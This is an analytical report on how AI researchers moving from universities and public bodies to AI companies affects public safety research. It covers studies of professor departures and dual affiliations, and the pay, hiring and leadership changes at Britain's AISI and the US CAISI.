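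Which result applies to a safety researcher depends on the employer. In a large computer science department, most colleagues work on other subjects, such as databases or chip design, and would probably carry on much as before if a safety researcher left. At a small nonprofit such as METR, colleagues are largely also co-authors, so a departure would probably be more like losing a co-author.

Taking a job at Google differs from dying or being dismissed. A researcher who changes jobs can still answer questions and, if the company allows it, keep writing with old collaborators, so the loss should be smaller than 5 to 8%. But the company may also hire those collaborators, which could add to the loss.

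### Students who arrive too late

Students depend on professors more than colleagues do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) studied what happened to students' AI start-ups after AI professors left for industry. Their 2022 manuscript covers 211 full or partial departures between 2004 and 2018, in which 149 professors took company jobs and 62 founded companies.

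Gofman and Jin compared graduates of universities that had lost more AI professors with graduates of universities that had lost fewer. When a university's loss of tenured AI professors four to six years before a class graduated was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, nearly 5% fewer of its graduates founded AI companies. Those who did raised 20% less early funding, or about $1.66 million less. Departures of untenured staff had no significant effect.

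More surprisingly, departures in the three years before graduation did not reduce start-up founding either, even though these students lost a professor in the middle of their degree. They had already had some teaching from the professor, whereas many of those who graduated four to six years after the departure had enrolled too late to have any. The founders in the sample also waited more than two years after graduating, on average, before starting a company. The loss of start-ups therefore appears at least six years after the professor leaves, when few people would think to connect the two.

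Gofman and Jin think the students lost specialised knowledge, and they tested several other explanations:

- The best students might have gone to other universities, but the number of new doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships did not fall.
- The university might have been in general decline, but its graduates' other software and internet start-ups did not suffer.
- Professors might have hired their best students and so kept them from founding companies. In that case, departures shortly before graduation should have mattered most, since those were the students the professors knew.

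The effect was also strongest for graduates with a master's degree or doctorate and for departures of deep learning professors, as one would expect if the cause was a lack of advanced knowledge.

AI start-ups are a poor proxy for safety research, and having fewer of them is not in itself a loss to safety. The 5% figure is therefore little help in estimating how many fewer safety researchers a university would produce. The explanation for the figure is more applicable, because safety research also needs advanced knowledge that students get largely from specialists. If a university has only one specialist in the subject, its students may have nobody else to learn from.

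Press accounts from July 2026 describe losses too recent for a study of this kind to cover. *Intelligenza artificiale* (De Agostini, 2026), another Italian summary of The Atlantic's article, reports that universities have cancelled courses because they had nobody to teach them. The head of electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley was among those who joined Anthropic.

张 reports that before Sanmi Koyejo joined Meta, one of his doctoral students at Stanford had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open-source model. 张 also reports that it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, warns that such departures will weaken open-source AI in the West. This would hurt safety research, because outside researchers can study an open model without asking a company for access.

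### One departing supervisor

A worked case shows how differently the loss of papers and the loss of training unfold. Suppose a professor who runs a university group on AI safety leaves for a company. The case assumes that:

- The professor writes 2 papers a year, close to the average of 2.09 among leavers, and writes 64% fewer from the day of the move onward.
- The group used to take one new doctoral student a year, and a doctorate takes five years.
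- Current students finish on time with other supervisors and lose nothing. Gofman and Jin's finding on departures shortly before graduation makes this plausible, though hardly certain.
- Half the students who would have joined the group later find another safety supervisor, and the other half go into different subjects.
- Of those who would have graduated in safety, 20% would have taken academic jobs, which was academia's share of new AI PhDs in 2022. Each would then have written 2 safety papers a year for the rest of the period.
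- The university doesn't hire another safety researcher.

The direct loss is about 1.3 papers a year (64% of 2) and starts immediately. The training loss starts in the sixth year, when the first student the professor never taught would have started work. From then on, academia's shortfall of safety researchers grows by a tenth of a researcher each year, because half the students change subject and a fifth of those would have stayed in academia.

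| Safety papers lost | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 13 | 13 |
| Training loss, if half the later students find another safety supervisor | 3 | 21 |
| Training loss, if none of them do | 6 | 42 |

In the main case, the yearly training loss overtakes the direct loss in year 12. Most of the damage comes after the first five years, so anyone who checked then would see only the professor's own missing papers and might conclude that the damage had levelled off.

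The later figures are much less certain than the early ones. If every later student finds another safety supervisor, the training loss disappears. The public loses more than the table shows if some graduates would have gone to a nonprofit such as METR or to a government institute, because the table counts only those who would have stayed in academia. The table also counts the papers that the professor publishes at the company as open literature. The university still loses both papers a year, and the papers published at the company no longer come from an independent researcher.

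The professor's co-authors could also publish less. If there were ten, each writing 2 papers a year, a 5 to 8% fall in their output would mean 1 to 1.6 fewer papers a year, about as many as the direct loss. That estimate is probably too high for an ordinary professor who is still alive, and it would include some joint papers already counted in the direct loss.

A professor who returns from a company after three years resumes their own research, but by then three years of students have chosen other supervisors or subjects.

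The most important assumption is that the university leaves its safety post unfilled. If it immediately hired an equally good safety researcher, there would be more open safety research than before the move, because the new professor would write 2 papers a year and the old one would still publish about 0.7 from the company. But if the new professor left another public-interest body to take the post, that body would have a vacancy instead, and the vacancy would pass from one employer to the next until someone new to the field, or someone leaving a company, filled it.

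## Do researchers who hold university and company posts at once do less public research?

Researchers who hold both posts probably do less public research, because they spend hours at the company that they would otherwise spend at the university, but nobody has measured how much less. In the best study of dual affiliation, AI researchers got more citations for papers they wrote with company colleagues than for those they wrote with university colleagues. This is evidence about the quality of the papers, but it doesn't show how many papers these researchers wrote or how many students went without a supervisor. The evidence concerns AI researchers in general or scientists in other fields, not safety researchers.

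### How many researchers have a second job

In the payroll records that Akcigit and colleagues used, 9.9% of AI researchers whose best-paid job was at a university also had a job outside academia in 2001–2016, and 11.5% did in 2017–2021. Earnings from second jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6% of these researchers' total pay. For researchers in all fields, the share with a second job barely changed (9.4% to 9.5%), and the share of pay from second jobs stayed at about 5%. AI researchers stand out only for the increase, since a larger share of all university employees (12.8%) had a second job in the later period.

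These figures leave out some of the people most involved with companies. A professor who earns more from a company than from the university counts as working in industry, so someone who spends four days a week at Google and one on campus would probably not appear as having two posts. The figures also miss most consulting, because American companies report payments to contractors on tax forms that don't feed into these payroll records. But they include second jobs with any employer outside higher education, not just companies, and could count a doctoral student's company internship in the quarter when it begins.

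The 2017–2021 figures imply that a second job added about 70% to a researcher's university salary, assuming that researchers with second jobs earned the same university salary as everyone else. The records don't include hours, so the time these jobs took is a guess. If companies paid 63% more than universities for the same work, which is the average gain among researchers who left, the extra income would correspond to about two days of work a week. At the very top, where companies paid five times as much as universities, it would correspond to less than one day.

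### Comparing researchers with themselves

Papers with company involvement at leading AI conferences received an average of 115 citations within five years, compared with 38 for those without. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, attributes most of this difference to companies hiring researchers whose work already attracts attention. He compared papers by the same person to remove this selection effect.

Yue, then at Harvard Business School, searched a publications database and found 3,965 AI researchers who had named both a university and a company as their employers on the same paper. He then collected the papers they had published in the years when they named both, which gave him 77,847 entries (a paper by two of these researchers counts twice). He compared each person's company papers with the university papers they wrote in the same year.

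Joelle Pineau, for instance, was both a professor at McGill University and a research leader at Facebook. In 2018 she wrote with industry colleagues about deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. With university colleagues she wrote about adapting cancer treatment in mice and about controlling a smart wheelchair. Yue compares the citations of two such sets of papers, adjusting for differences between universities and in the co-authors' experience.

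Yue counted citations over five years for the 47,411 entries that were old enough, and divided them by the average for the paper's field and year. Company papers received 12% more citations than university papers under a statistical method that limits the influence of a few very highly cited papers, and 44% more under one that gives those papers more weight. Company papers were also 54% more likely to be among the most cited 5%.

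These percentages compare two extremes, papers whose authors all listed only companies as affiliations and papers whose authors listed no companies. Only 5% of the entries were all-company papers. Among entries with any company involvement, the company share of authorship averaged about 45%. For a paper with that share, Yue's estimates imply a gain of roughly 6% to 18%.

Yue calls the result a conditional correlation rather than an effect of company involvement. The study is a draft from October 2023, and Yue's August 2024 CV still listed it as in preparation for journal submission (Yue, 2024). The citation results cover only papers published before 2018, a period when Google and Facebook let their researchers publish much of their work. A company post with tighter secrecy could affect open research quite differently.

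### Resources against constraints

Yue explains his results with a simple model, in which a company gives researchers better resources but constrains what they study. A researcher starts with several ideas for a paper, each with a scientific value and a value to the company. At a university, the researcher pursues the idea with the highest scientific value, but at a company, the researcher pursues the idea worth most to the company. The model treats the company's additional computing power, data and engineering help as a multiplier, *R*, on the scientific value of the chosen idea. *R* is 1 at a university.

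The table gives an invented example in which *R* is 1.5 at the company.

| Idea | Scientific value | Value to the company | Quality of the paper at the university | Quality of the paper at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7.5 |

The researcher picks A at the university and writes a paper worth 10, but picks B at the company and writes one worth 12. The company paper is better even though its idea is worse. If *R* were only 1.1, the company paper would be worth 8.8, and science would be better off with the university paper. The two papers are worth the same when *R* is 1.25.

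Now suppose that idea A is also the most valuable to the company. The researcher then picks it in both places, and the company paper is worth 15. In this case the constraint doesn't lower the paper's value, and the resources still raise it by as much as before. Yue explains the wider citation gap among breakthrough papers this way.

Two other results fit the model. First, the gap was larger when the company did more research, which Yue uses as a rough measure of its resources. More than 20 companies contributed to the overall gap, but they were mostly big technology firms. Second, researchers worked on different subjects with their company colleagues. Papers with full company involvement were 53% less likely to be in medicine, 74% less likely to be in biochemistry, and about 7 percentage points more likely to be in computer science.

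These subject labels are too coarse to reveal much about safety research, most of which falls within computer science. A researcher could switch from testing whether AI systems deceive people to making a product follow instructions more reliably, and the label would stay the same. The model itself is still useful here. A company wants its systems to do what it intends, so its interests overlap with the public's on many alignment questions, and it has considerable resources. A dual post may well produce better alignment papers. The constraint is likely to hinder research much more when the question is whether the company should delay a release.

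The model also assumes that professors choose whatever earns the most scientific credit. Repeating a known safety test on each new model earns little credit, so in the model neither a professor nor a company researcher would do it. Anyone who blames company posts for this work being neglected has to show that professors without such posts would have done it.

### What citations per paper leave out

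Yue deliberately did not study how many papers people wrote in total. Dual-affiliated researchers choose how to divide their time, so a count of papers would mix up how productive each workplace is with how many hours they spend there. That choice makes sense for comparing workplaces, but the hours are a large part of what matters for research capacity.

If an average company paper receives 12% to 44% more citations than a university paper, the total citations of a researcher with both posts will not fall as long as they publish at least 69% to 89% as many papers per company hour as per university hour, however they divide the week. Researchers who leave for a company altogether publish about 36% as much as expected. If people with dual posts published at that rate on their company time, they would earn only about 40% to 52% as many citations per company hour as per university hour. They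 may do much better, since many presumably negotiate the right to publish before they accept. But even if their total citations did not fall, fewer of their papers would come from a public-interest body.

Using a person's university papers as the comparison group is also a problem, because the company job may have made those papers worse. Suppose every paper a professor writes would normally receive 20 citations. The professor takes a company post and has less time for university projects, so those papers now receive 17. The company papers still receive 20. Yue's method would show an 18% gain from the company post, even though the only change was that the university work got worse.

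Yue considers a spillover in the opposite direction, where ideas from the company might improve a researcher's university papers. The true benefit of company involvement would then be larger than his estimate. He regards this as the only plausible kind of spillover, which seems too confident because people with two jobs are often short of time.

Researchers may also save their best ideas for the company. Yue replies that they would have little reason to do so unless the company's resources made those ideas more valuable, which is what his model assumes. He also looks at papers written with at least one previous co-author, because researchers are less likely to have formed those teams around one promising idea. In these papers the gap shrinks only slightly, from 12.5% to 10.8% on his more cautious method. Yue's first reply is a good defence of the claim that companies help research, but universities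 would still be left with the weaker ideas.

The study's results do not cover teaching or university service, such as running admissions or sitting on hiring committees. Pineau spent half her time on university research but had stopped teaching, according to a 2019 press account that Yue quotes. Yue's method would still count her papers from McGill in full. If a colleague takes over the teaching, that colleague may do less research, and a comparison of Pineau's own papers would not detect the loss.

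### Hidden affiliations and conflicts of interest

According to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language-processing software, an academic who also works for a company has a conflict of interest by definition. This is true even if the conflict never affects their work, but readers can only take it into account if they know about it.

The affiliations listed on papers suggest that few researchers hold university and company posts at once. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* cites an earlier study in which at most 4.6% of authors in any discipline listed both a university and a company. But affiliations can be incomplete. In Yue's data, 56% of the entries name no company for any author, even though the researcher named one on another paper that year. Yue thinks researchers tend to leave the company out when they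 work with their university team, but some may have changed jobs during the year.

Researchers who leave a company affiliation off a paper probably don't do so out of embarrassment, since Yue notes that AI researchers usually consider such an affiliation prestigious. Omitting it is also reasonable if the company had no part in the work. But a policymaker who reads a university paper on the risks of chatbots may not know that its author also works for a company that sells them.

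The same concern has come up in economics. Since May 2026, Google and Anthropic have hired three leading professors who study AI's effect on jobs, from Stanford and the universities of Chicago and Virginia, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. They will help produce research for decision-makers in government and business. Some observers fear that company backing will influence how the professors approach the work and which solutions they propose. Keeping a university title would not remove that influence and might make the research look more independent than it is.

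### Working with a company without joining it

Times Higher Education's *Dual appointments 'fail to improve' collaboration with industry* (2018) reports on a survey of 7,773 European researchers. Those with a second appointment in the private sector were less likely to collaborate with someone outside academia, while those with one in the public sector were more likely to. Overall, 16% held a second appointment in either sector, and 53% collaborated outside academia. These results give little support to universities' common hope that a professor with a company post will bring in other partners.

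Mattia Cattaneo, Michele Meoli and Hugo Horta, who analysed the survey, suggest several reasons. The typical academic with a private-sector post worked in medical sciences and had no teaching load, so may have had weaker ties to the university. Many dual posts were also fixed-term, which gives people little time to build partnerships. Cattaneo thinks these academics care more about money than others do and already represent the business side of the relationship.

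The data come from 2011 to 2013 and can't show whether the company post or the lack of other collaborators came first. They also cover partnerships, not research output. For AI safety, the result is at most a reason to doubt that a professor's job at one company will give the university access to other companies. A rival company might be more reluctant to share an unreleased model with that professor.

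Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis (2019), in *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, studied academics who collaborated with companies, though not necessarily as employees. Comparing them with other academics is usually unfair because companies prefer applied projects, which may lead to fewer papers whoever works on them. To avoid this problem, Bikard and colleagues found 33 cases in which two or three teams had published roughly the same discovery at about the same time. In each case, at least one academic team had worked with a company and at least one had not. The shared discovery gave the teams in each case the same scientific and commercial opportunities to pursue.

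The academics with company partners went on to produce 50% more follow-on publications, weighted by citations, and fewer patents. Their publications on other subjects did not fall. They had not been more productive beforehand and, if anything, had published slightly less. The benefit came mainly from discoveries with both commercial and scientific potential, and from partnerships with established firms rather than start-ups. Bikard and colleagues think the partners divided the work, with the company pursuing products and the academics pursuing the science.

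The sample of 33 discoveries is small, and the companies may have chosen partners whose promise did not yet show in their publication records. Bikard and colleagues also cite two studies with contrary findings. In one, by Toole and Czarnitzki, life scientists published 19% fewer papers a year after becoming involved in for-profit firms through an American programme for small businesses. The other, a survey of 1,060 German academics, linked company sponsorship to a higher chance of a full or partial ban on publishing (35%, compared with 11%).

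The two findings about output are compatible if the effect depends on how much commercial work the academic does. In a collaboration, company staff do that work and the academic can concentrate on research, whereas a scientist who helps run a firm has to do some of it. A researcher with a dual post could resemble the collaborators if the company leaves them free to publish, or the scientists in the small firms if they have product deadlines. If this explanation is right, a public-interest body might get much of the benefit of company resources through joint projects, without giving up its researchers' hours.

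Joint work between academic and company researchers is uncommon in AI. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) covers AI preprints, papers released before peer review, from January 2021 to December 2025. Papers with both academic and company authors typically appeared only 23% to 37% as often as they would have if authors had teamed up at random. Research output grew over these years, but joint work did not grow comparably.

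### The dispute of 2018

The best-known argument about dual posts took place in 2018, when Facebook was recruiting professors for its AI research group. Announcing its latest recruits that July, Facebook (2018) argued that dual affiliation let researchers keep teaching, advise students and publish regularly. It compared the arrangement with the way many professors of medicine, law and business work. Its examples included Pineau at McGill, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra at Georgia Tech, and Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, at New York University.

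LeCun spent 80% of his time at Facebook, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*. The company had hired at least a dozen AI researchers into dual roles, and said it avoided taking too many from any one faculty. When critics accused it of causing a brain drain, LeCun told reporters that Facebook saw universities as partners and not places to poach from, GeekWire reported.

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with two other professors in a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". According to Axios, they argued that dual affiliation harms students and hinders research and innovation. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University had a related complaint about company research in general. He said an academic might ask how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might ask whether people who post sad things use the product for longer.

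Jitendra Malik, who had recently joined Facebook and still advised students at Berkeley, defended company research, saying that researchers there set their own agendas, could publish results that reflected poorly on their employer, and spent less time chasing grants. Some of the hours that a university loses to a company post are therefore not lost research, because they would have gone on grant applications. Malik's account of his freedom is first-hand, but he was a current employee in his first year.

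Yue's later results partly support both sides. Company papers drew more citations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that dual affiliation impairs research. The change in subjects fits DeDeo's worry that companies ask different questions. The evidence about students is more limited. Facebook said its dual-affiliation model let people continue teaching, but Pineau, one of its examples, had stopped by the following year. One case doesn't show that students generally lose out, but it does show that researchers who are allowed to keep teaching may still stop.

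Oren Etzioni, who ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, proposed that professors split their time 50–50 instead of 80–20. The university would get two and a half times as many hours as it got from someone on LeCun's schedule. Under the break-even rule for second posts, the arrangement would be worthwhile if the chance of losing the professor otherwise exceeded 50%, rather than 80%. But a company may not accept an even split. If it insists on four days a week, the university must still choose between accepting one day and risking getting none.

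The critics Axios interviewed preferred that companies instead pay for university chairs, fellowships and grants. Professors would then keep spending their working hours at the university, but they might not be independent of the companies. Pineau's university research on healthcare already had funding from Google, Samsung and Huawei.

### What has become of these posts

LeCun held both posts for almost twelve years. He joined Facebook, now called Meta, in December 2013, and by November 2025 he had told colleagues that he planned to leave and launch a start-up, according to Fortune (2025). He was still a professor at New York University, so throughout that period the university had kept some of the time of one of the field's most influential researchers. But it could not count on getting back the other four days of his week, since a start-up would also take up his time.

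Such long arrangements were unusual in Yue's data, where most of the researchers he identified named both a university and a company in only one year of their publishing careers. Some may have returned to full-time university work afterwards, and others may have left for good. A dual post preserves some public research if it delays a researcher's exit, but if it leads to the exit, the university eventually loses all the work that person was doing there.

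No comparable count exists for the years since ChatGPT. In most of the moves that drew attention in 2026, professors joined companies outright or went on sabbatical, rather than splitting their time between the two. A professor on a full-time company sabbatical gives the university less time than LeCun did at one day a week, at least until the sabbatical ends.

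## Can government AI safety institutes recruit and keep researchers?

Britain's AISI has hired a sizeable research staff for far less than companies pay, but how long they stay is unknown. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has a much smaller budget and lost two directors in 2026. Of the senior departures from either institute described below, none with a recorded reason or destination was for a company job. This is weak evidence about ordinary researchers, because their departures rarely make the news and companies probably want them more than they want administrators.

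### How AISI pays above the usual scales

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which lets it offer total pay well above the base salary. The allowance is part of normal pay, and staff can spend it as they like, according to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised for a research lead at up to £145,000, with £68,770 in base salary and £76,230 in allowance. Its newer advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, had a deadline of 30 September 2026 and offered the same maximum, split differently between salary and allowance. According to both advertisements, the job is outside the government's pay framework for digital, data and technology staff because it requires deep expertise in frontier AI.

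| Level | Total pay, 2025 and 2026 | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

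Base salaries rose by 8% to 12% between the two advertisements, but AISI cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds, so a new recruit's total pay stayed the same while prices and company salaries rose. The recruit's pension improved slightly, because AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary and nothing on the allowance. At the top level, the higher base adds about £1,700 a year to AISI's contribution, if the contribution rate was the same in 2025. If AISI paid that rate on the full £145,000 of total pay, it would contribute about £42,000 instead of £21,600.

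AISI's salaries are high for the civil service but low compared with those at AI companies. Even the lowest AISI salary in the table is nearly twice the civil service median, which Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025) gives as £35,680 for 2024–25. Fudzilla also reports that software engineers at OpenAI start on about $238,000, whereas The Star converts AISI's £145,000 to about $195,000. A starting engineer at OpenAI may therefore earn more than AISI's most senior researchers, other than its leaders. London salaries tend to be lower than Californian ones, though, so the gap might be smaller for a researcher who wants to stay in London.

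AISI could probably afford a higher maximum salary. If it paid 100 technical staff £145,000 each, their salaries and pensions would cost about £17 million a year before payroll taxes, or a quarter of its £66 million budget. It also has to pay for other staff and research grants, but the maximum still seems to reflect mainly a decision about how much public servants should earn. Paying more to a few researchers whom companies are trying to hire would cost little, but it could annoy colleagues elsewhere in government who already earn much less.

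### Hiring without open competition

AISI also had to hire faster than the civil service usually does. The British civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, which the Civil Service Commission regulates. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that it wanted to recruit people who were used to starting work about a week after applying.

The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, which was to exempt appointments from open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission do this when the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's parent ministry argued that the institute had to start work quickly and needed skills that the rest of government did not have.

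The Commission then tried a new "class approval", which let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition if the type of role and the hiring process met set conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored how AISI used the approval, later increased the number of exceptions, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

The Commission considers the pilot a success, and Jade Leung, then a senior figure at AISI, said it had let the institute compete for sought-after people, though both had a stake in the scheme. The Commission does not say how many people AISI hired this way or how long hiring now takes. The 2026 red team advertisement lists six possible stages, from an initial assessment to a final interview with senior leaders, which would be hard to fit into a week, although some candidates skip stages. AISI also still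 advertises jobs, and it promised fair and open competition in its 2025 advertisement, so exceptions add to the normal route rather than replace it.

Exceptions may help AISI more with recruiting people than with keeping them. The Commission describes them as a way to obtain specialist skills "for a fixed period", so people who join this way presumably have fixed-term contracts. A company can more easily hire a researcher whose contract is about to end, even one who was happy at AISI.

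The exceptions also reveal little about staffing. As a safeguard, the Commission publishes those at senior grades (Pay Band 2 and above). Most researchers are probably below that level, so outsiders can't use the list to count them.

### Who accepts less money

Instead of higher pay, AISI offers early access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power, and freedom to pursue research without pressure to build products. Academics often join companies for the computing power and early access, so on these two points AISI competes with companies better than universities do.

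However, AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train the leading models, The Star reports, and the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. A researcher who wants to study training would learn more at a company, and one who wants to publish everything would be better off at a university.

Many of AISI's staff have given up pay packages worth millions of dollars, according to The Star. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old Harvard graduate who leads its red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Geoffrey Irving led teams at AI companies before joining AISI, his first government job. In *Why I joined AISI*, he writes that he made the move partly because he thought coordination was important and received too few resources.

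These people all accepted jobs at AISI. Others may have turned it down over pay without being reported in the press, and The Star itself calls recruitment a challenge. Some employees describe their work as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they always expected to leave. If people accept low pay because they expect to stay only two or three years, that expectation helps AISI recruit them but will make them harder to keep.

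### How many people work at AISI?

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) put its technical staff at more than 100. A month earlier, The Star had reported roughly 100 employees in total. The two figures can't both be exact, because AISI also employs people in policy, operations and strategy.

AISI grew from nothing to about 100 people in just under three years, a net gain of around 35 a year. It would have grown equally fast if it had hired 40 people a year and lost 5, or hired 70 and lost 35. In the second case, its staff would have been much less experienced and would have spent a large part of their time interviewing and training.

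Vacancies are also a poor measure of retention. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had eight listings on its job board, and at least four asked for expressions of interest instead of describing a specific job. A short list could mean that few people were leaving, that AISI had filled its posts quickly, or that it had frozen recruitment in some teams.

### Changes among AISI's leaders

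AISI's website listed five leaders in June 2026: an interim director, a chief technology officer, a chief scientist, a research director and a chair. By late November, three no longer held those posts.

AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned in August to his old position at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and long-time government adviser who helped set up the institute. Nate Burnikell, who came from AISI's former parent ministry, became chief strategy officer. Both were still in charge at the end of November, when they wrote to the prime minister as AISI's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI lost a leader when Beaumont left, but he stayed in government,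 and his departure was expected because his post was interim.

Leung stepped down as chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September. The Cabinet Office cited "personal circumstances". She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. None of her announced posts is at an AI company. AISI lost a full-time technical leader but kept some access to her advice.

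Irving's case is less clear. AISI's careers page, in a copy from 23 November 2026, lists him as its former chief scientist, so he probably left the post between June and November. It also lists Yarin Gal, a professor, as its former research director. Gal must have left that post earlier, since Chris Summerfield held it by June. The page gives no reason or destination for either man, and both could still work at AISI in other roles.

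Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create AISI, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years advising on technology policy (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)). He was a policy adviser, so his departure is weak evidence about how well AISI keeps its researchers.

Three of AISI's leaders changed posts within months of the July 2026 reorganisation. The timing fits Ian Hogarth's warning about the reorganisation's effect on staff, but the documented reasons for two of the moves are the end of an interim posting and personal circumstances. No reason is documented for Irving's move.

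### CAISI's losses

CAISI has far less money to spend on staff than AISI. If it paid everyone $195,000, AISI's maximum salary in dollars, its $10 million a year would cover 51 salaries and leave almost nothing for computing, travel or pensions. To hire more people, it would have to pay them less, which would make it even less competitive with companies. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

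CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, Collin Burns lasted less than a week in the job in April 2026, and reports at the time suggested that the government forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute. Other company researchers who were thinking of joining CAISI might reasonably have concluded from these reports that they could give up a large salary and then lose the new job for political reasons. AISI, by contrast, advertises its former Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind employees as a reason to join.

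Chris Fall, the next director, resigned in July after about three months. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Donald Trump's first term. The administration did not disclose why he left. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent body NIST, took over as acting director. The Associated Press found that CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

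By the time Fall left, CAISI had less to offer an ambitious researcher. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Such an order removes a recruiting advantage, since scientists often accept lower pay in return for permission to publish. In July, the White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. This makes it harder for CAISI to promise recruits any influence.

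CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The government would keep all three officials. Whether public research loses anything depends on whether they continue to evaluate models and on who decides what they may report.

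### Losses to companies and losses to politics

The table sorts these departures by what is known about the cause. Burns's entry relies on unconfirmed reports, and the White House moves were still planned when CNA reported them.

| Who | When | Destination or reason | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar, AISI co-creator | August 2024 | Not established | Unknown |
| Yarin Gal, AISI research director | By June 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
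| Geoffrey Irving, AISI chief scientist | June to November 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
| Adam Beaumont, AISI interim director | August 2026 | Returned to GCHQ | End of a temporary role |
| Jade Leung, AISI chief technology officer | September 2026 | Personal circumstances; now vice-chair | Partial, personal |
| Collin Burns, CAISI director | April 2026 | Reportedly forced out over past work at Anthropic | Political |
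| Chris Fall, CAISI director | July 2026 | Reason not disclosed | Unknown |
| Three senior CAISI officials | Planned in October 2026 | White House | Reorganisation |

It isn't established where four of the seven named people went or why they left. Companies could account for anywhere from 0% to 57% of these departures, depending on how many of the four went to companies, so the table can't show whether companies are a large or small part of the problem.

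It does show that a public institute can lose people without any company making an offer. If the reports about Burns are right, matching company salaries would not have saved his job.

Leaders are also a poor sample of the staff as a whole. Directors spend much of the day on budgets, ministers and other agencies, and political disputes affect them first. A researcher who is good at breaking a model's safeguards has skills that a company can use immediately. Companies could hire away many more of AISI's researchers than its directors, and a list of leadership changes would not show it.

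### A unit that could not spend its budget

Better data on hiring are available for the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) than for either safety institute. This British government unit builds AI tools for civil servants, so it competes for technical staff but does not do safety research. In the year to March 2025 it spent £5 million of its £12 million budget, including £3.7 million on salaries. Its ministry said the underspend was "primarily driven by delays in recruitment", according to Fudzilla's summary of a Financial Times investigation. In February 2024 the government had promised 70 staff, but i.AI had 46 at the start of June 2025.

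Salaries for missing staff can't directly account for most of the unspent £7 million. If i.AI had employed 46 people all year, they would have cost about £80,000 each, and 24 more would have added about £1.9 million. That total would be higher if i.AI had fewer than 46 staff for much of the year. The rest of the £7 million was presumably meant for projects that had to wait for staff, or went unspent for other reasons.

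Recent vacancies at i.AI had attracted nearly 250 applications, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter, so a shortage of applicants was not obviously the problem. The unit may have found too few good candidates, taken too long to decide, or lost the best ones to better offers. The last explanation is plausible because average pay at i.AI was £67,300, close to the bottom of AISI's technical pay range. The ministry disputed that i.AI had trouble hiring, saying that it wanted the best people and that finding them could take time.

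AISI has built up a larger staff than i.AI. It also pays more and has been able to hire without open competition since its 2024 pilot, so pay and hiring rules may have helped. But AISI is some months older, works on a different problem and can offer researchers unreleased models to test, any of which might explain its larger staff. The extra £120 million that the government has promised AISI will add research capacity only as fast as the institute can hire.

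### What turnover figures could settle

Neither AISI's careers page nor the Civil Service Commission's account of AISI's hiring includes a turnover rate. The Associated Press says that CAISI "has experienced departures" but gives no number. AISI can attract people at £145,000 or less, but these sources don't show whether it can keep them.

A turnover rate alone could mislead, because AISI seems to expect some of its staff to leave. Suppose two institutes each keep a constant staff of 100 researchers. If researchers stay for an average of two years at the first and four at the second, the first has to replace 50 a year and the second 25. The first looks worse, but it might be sending people back to universities and nonprofits with new skills, while most of those who leave the second go to companies. To measure the loss to companies, an institute would have to publish how many people leave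 each year, how long they had been there, and what kind of employer they went to. Anonymous totals would be enough, as long as no group was so small that readers could identify its members.

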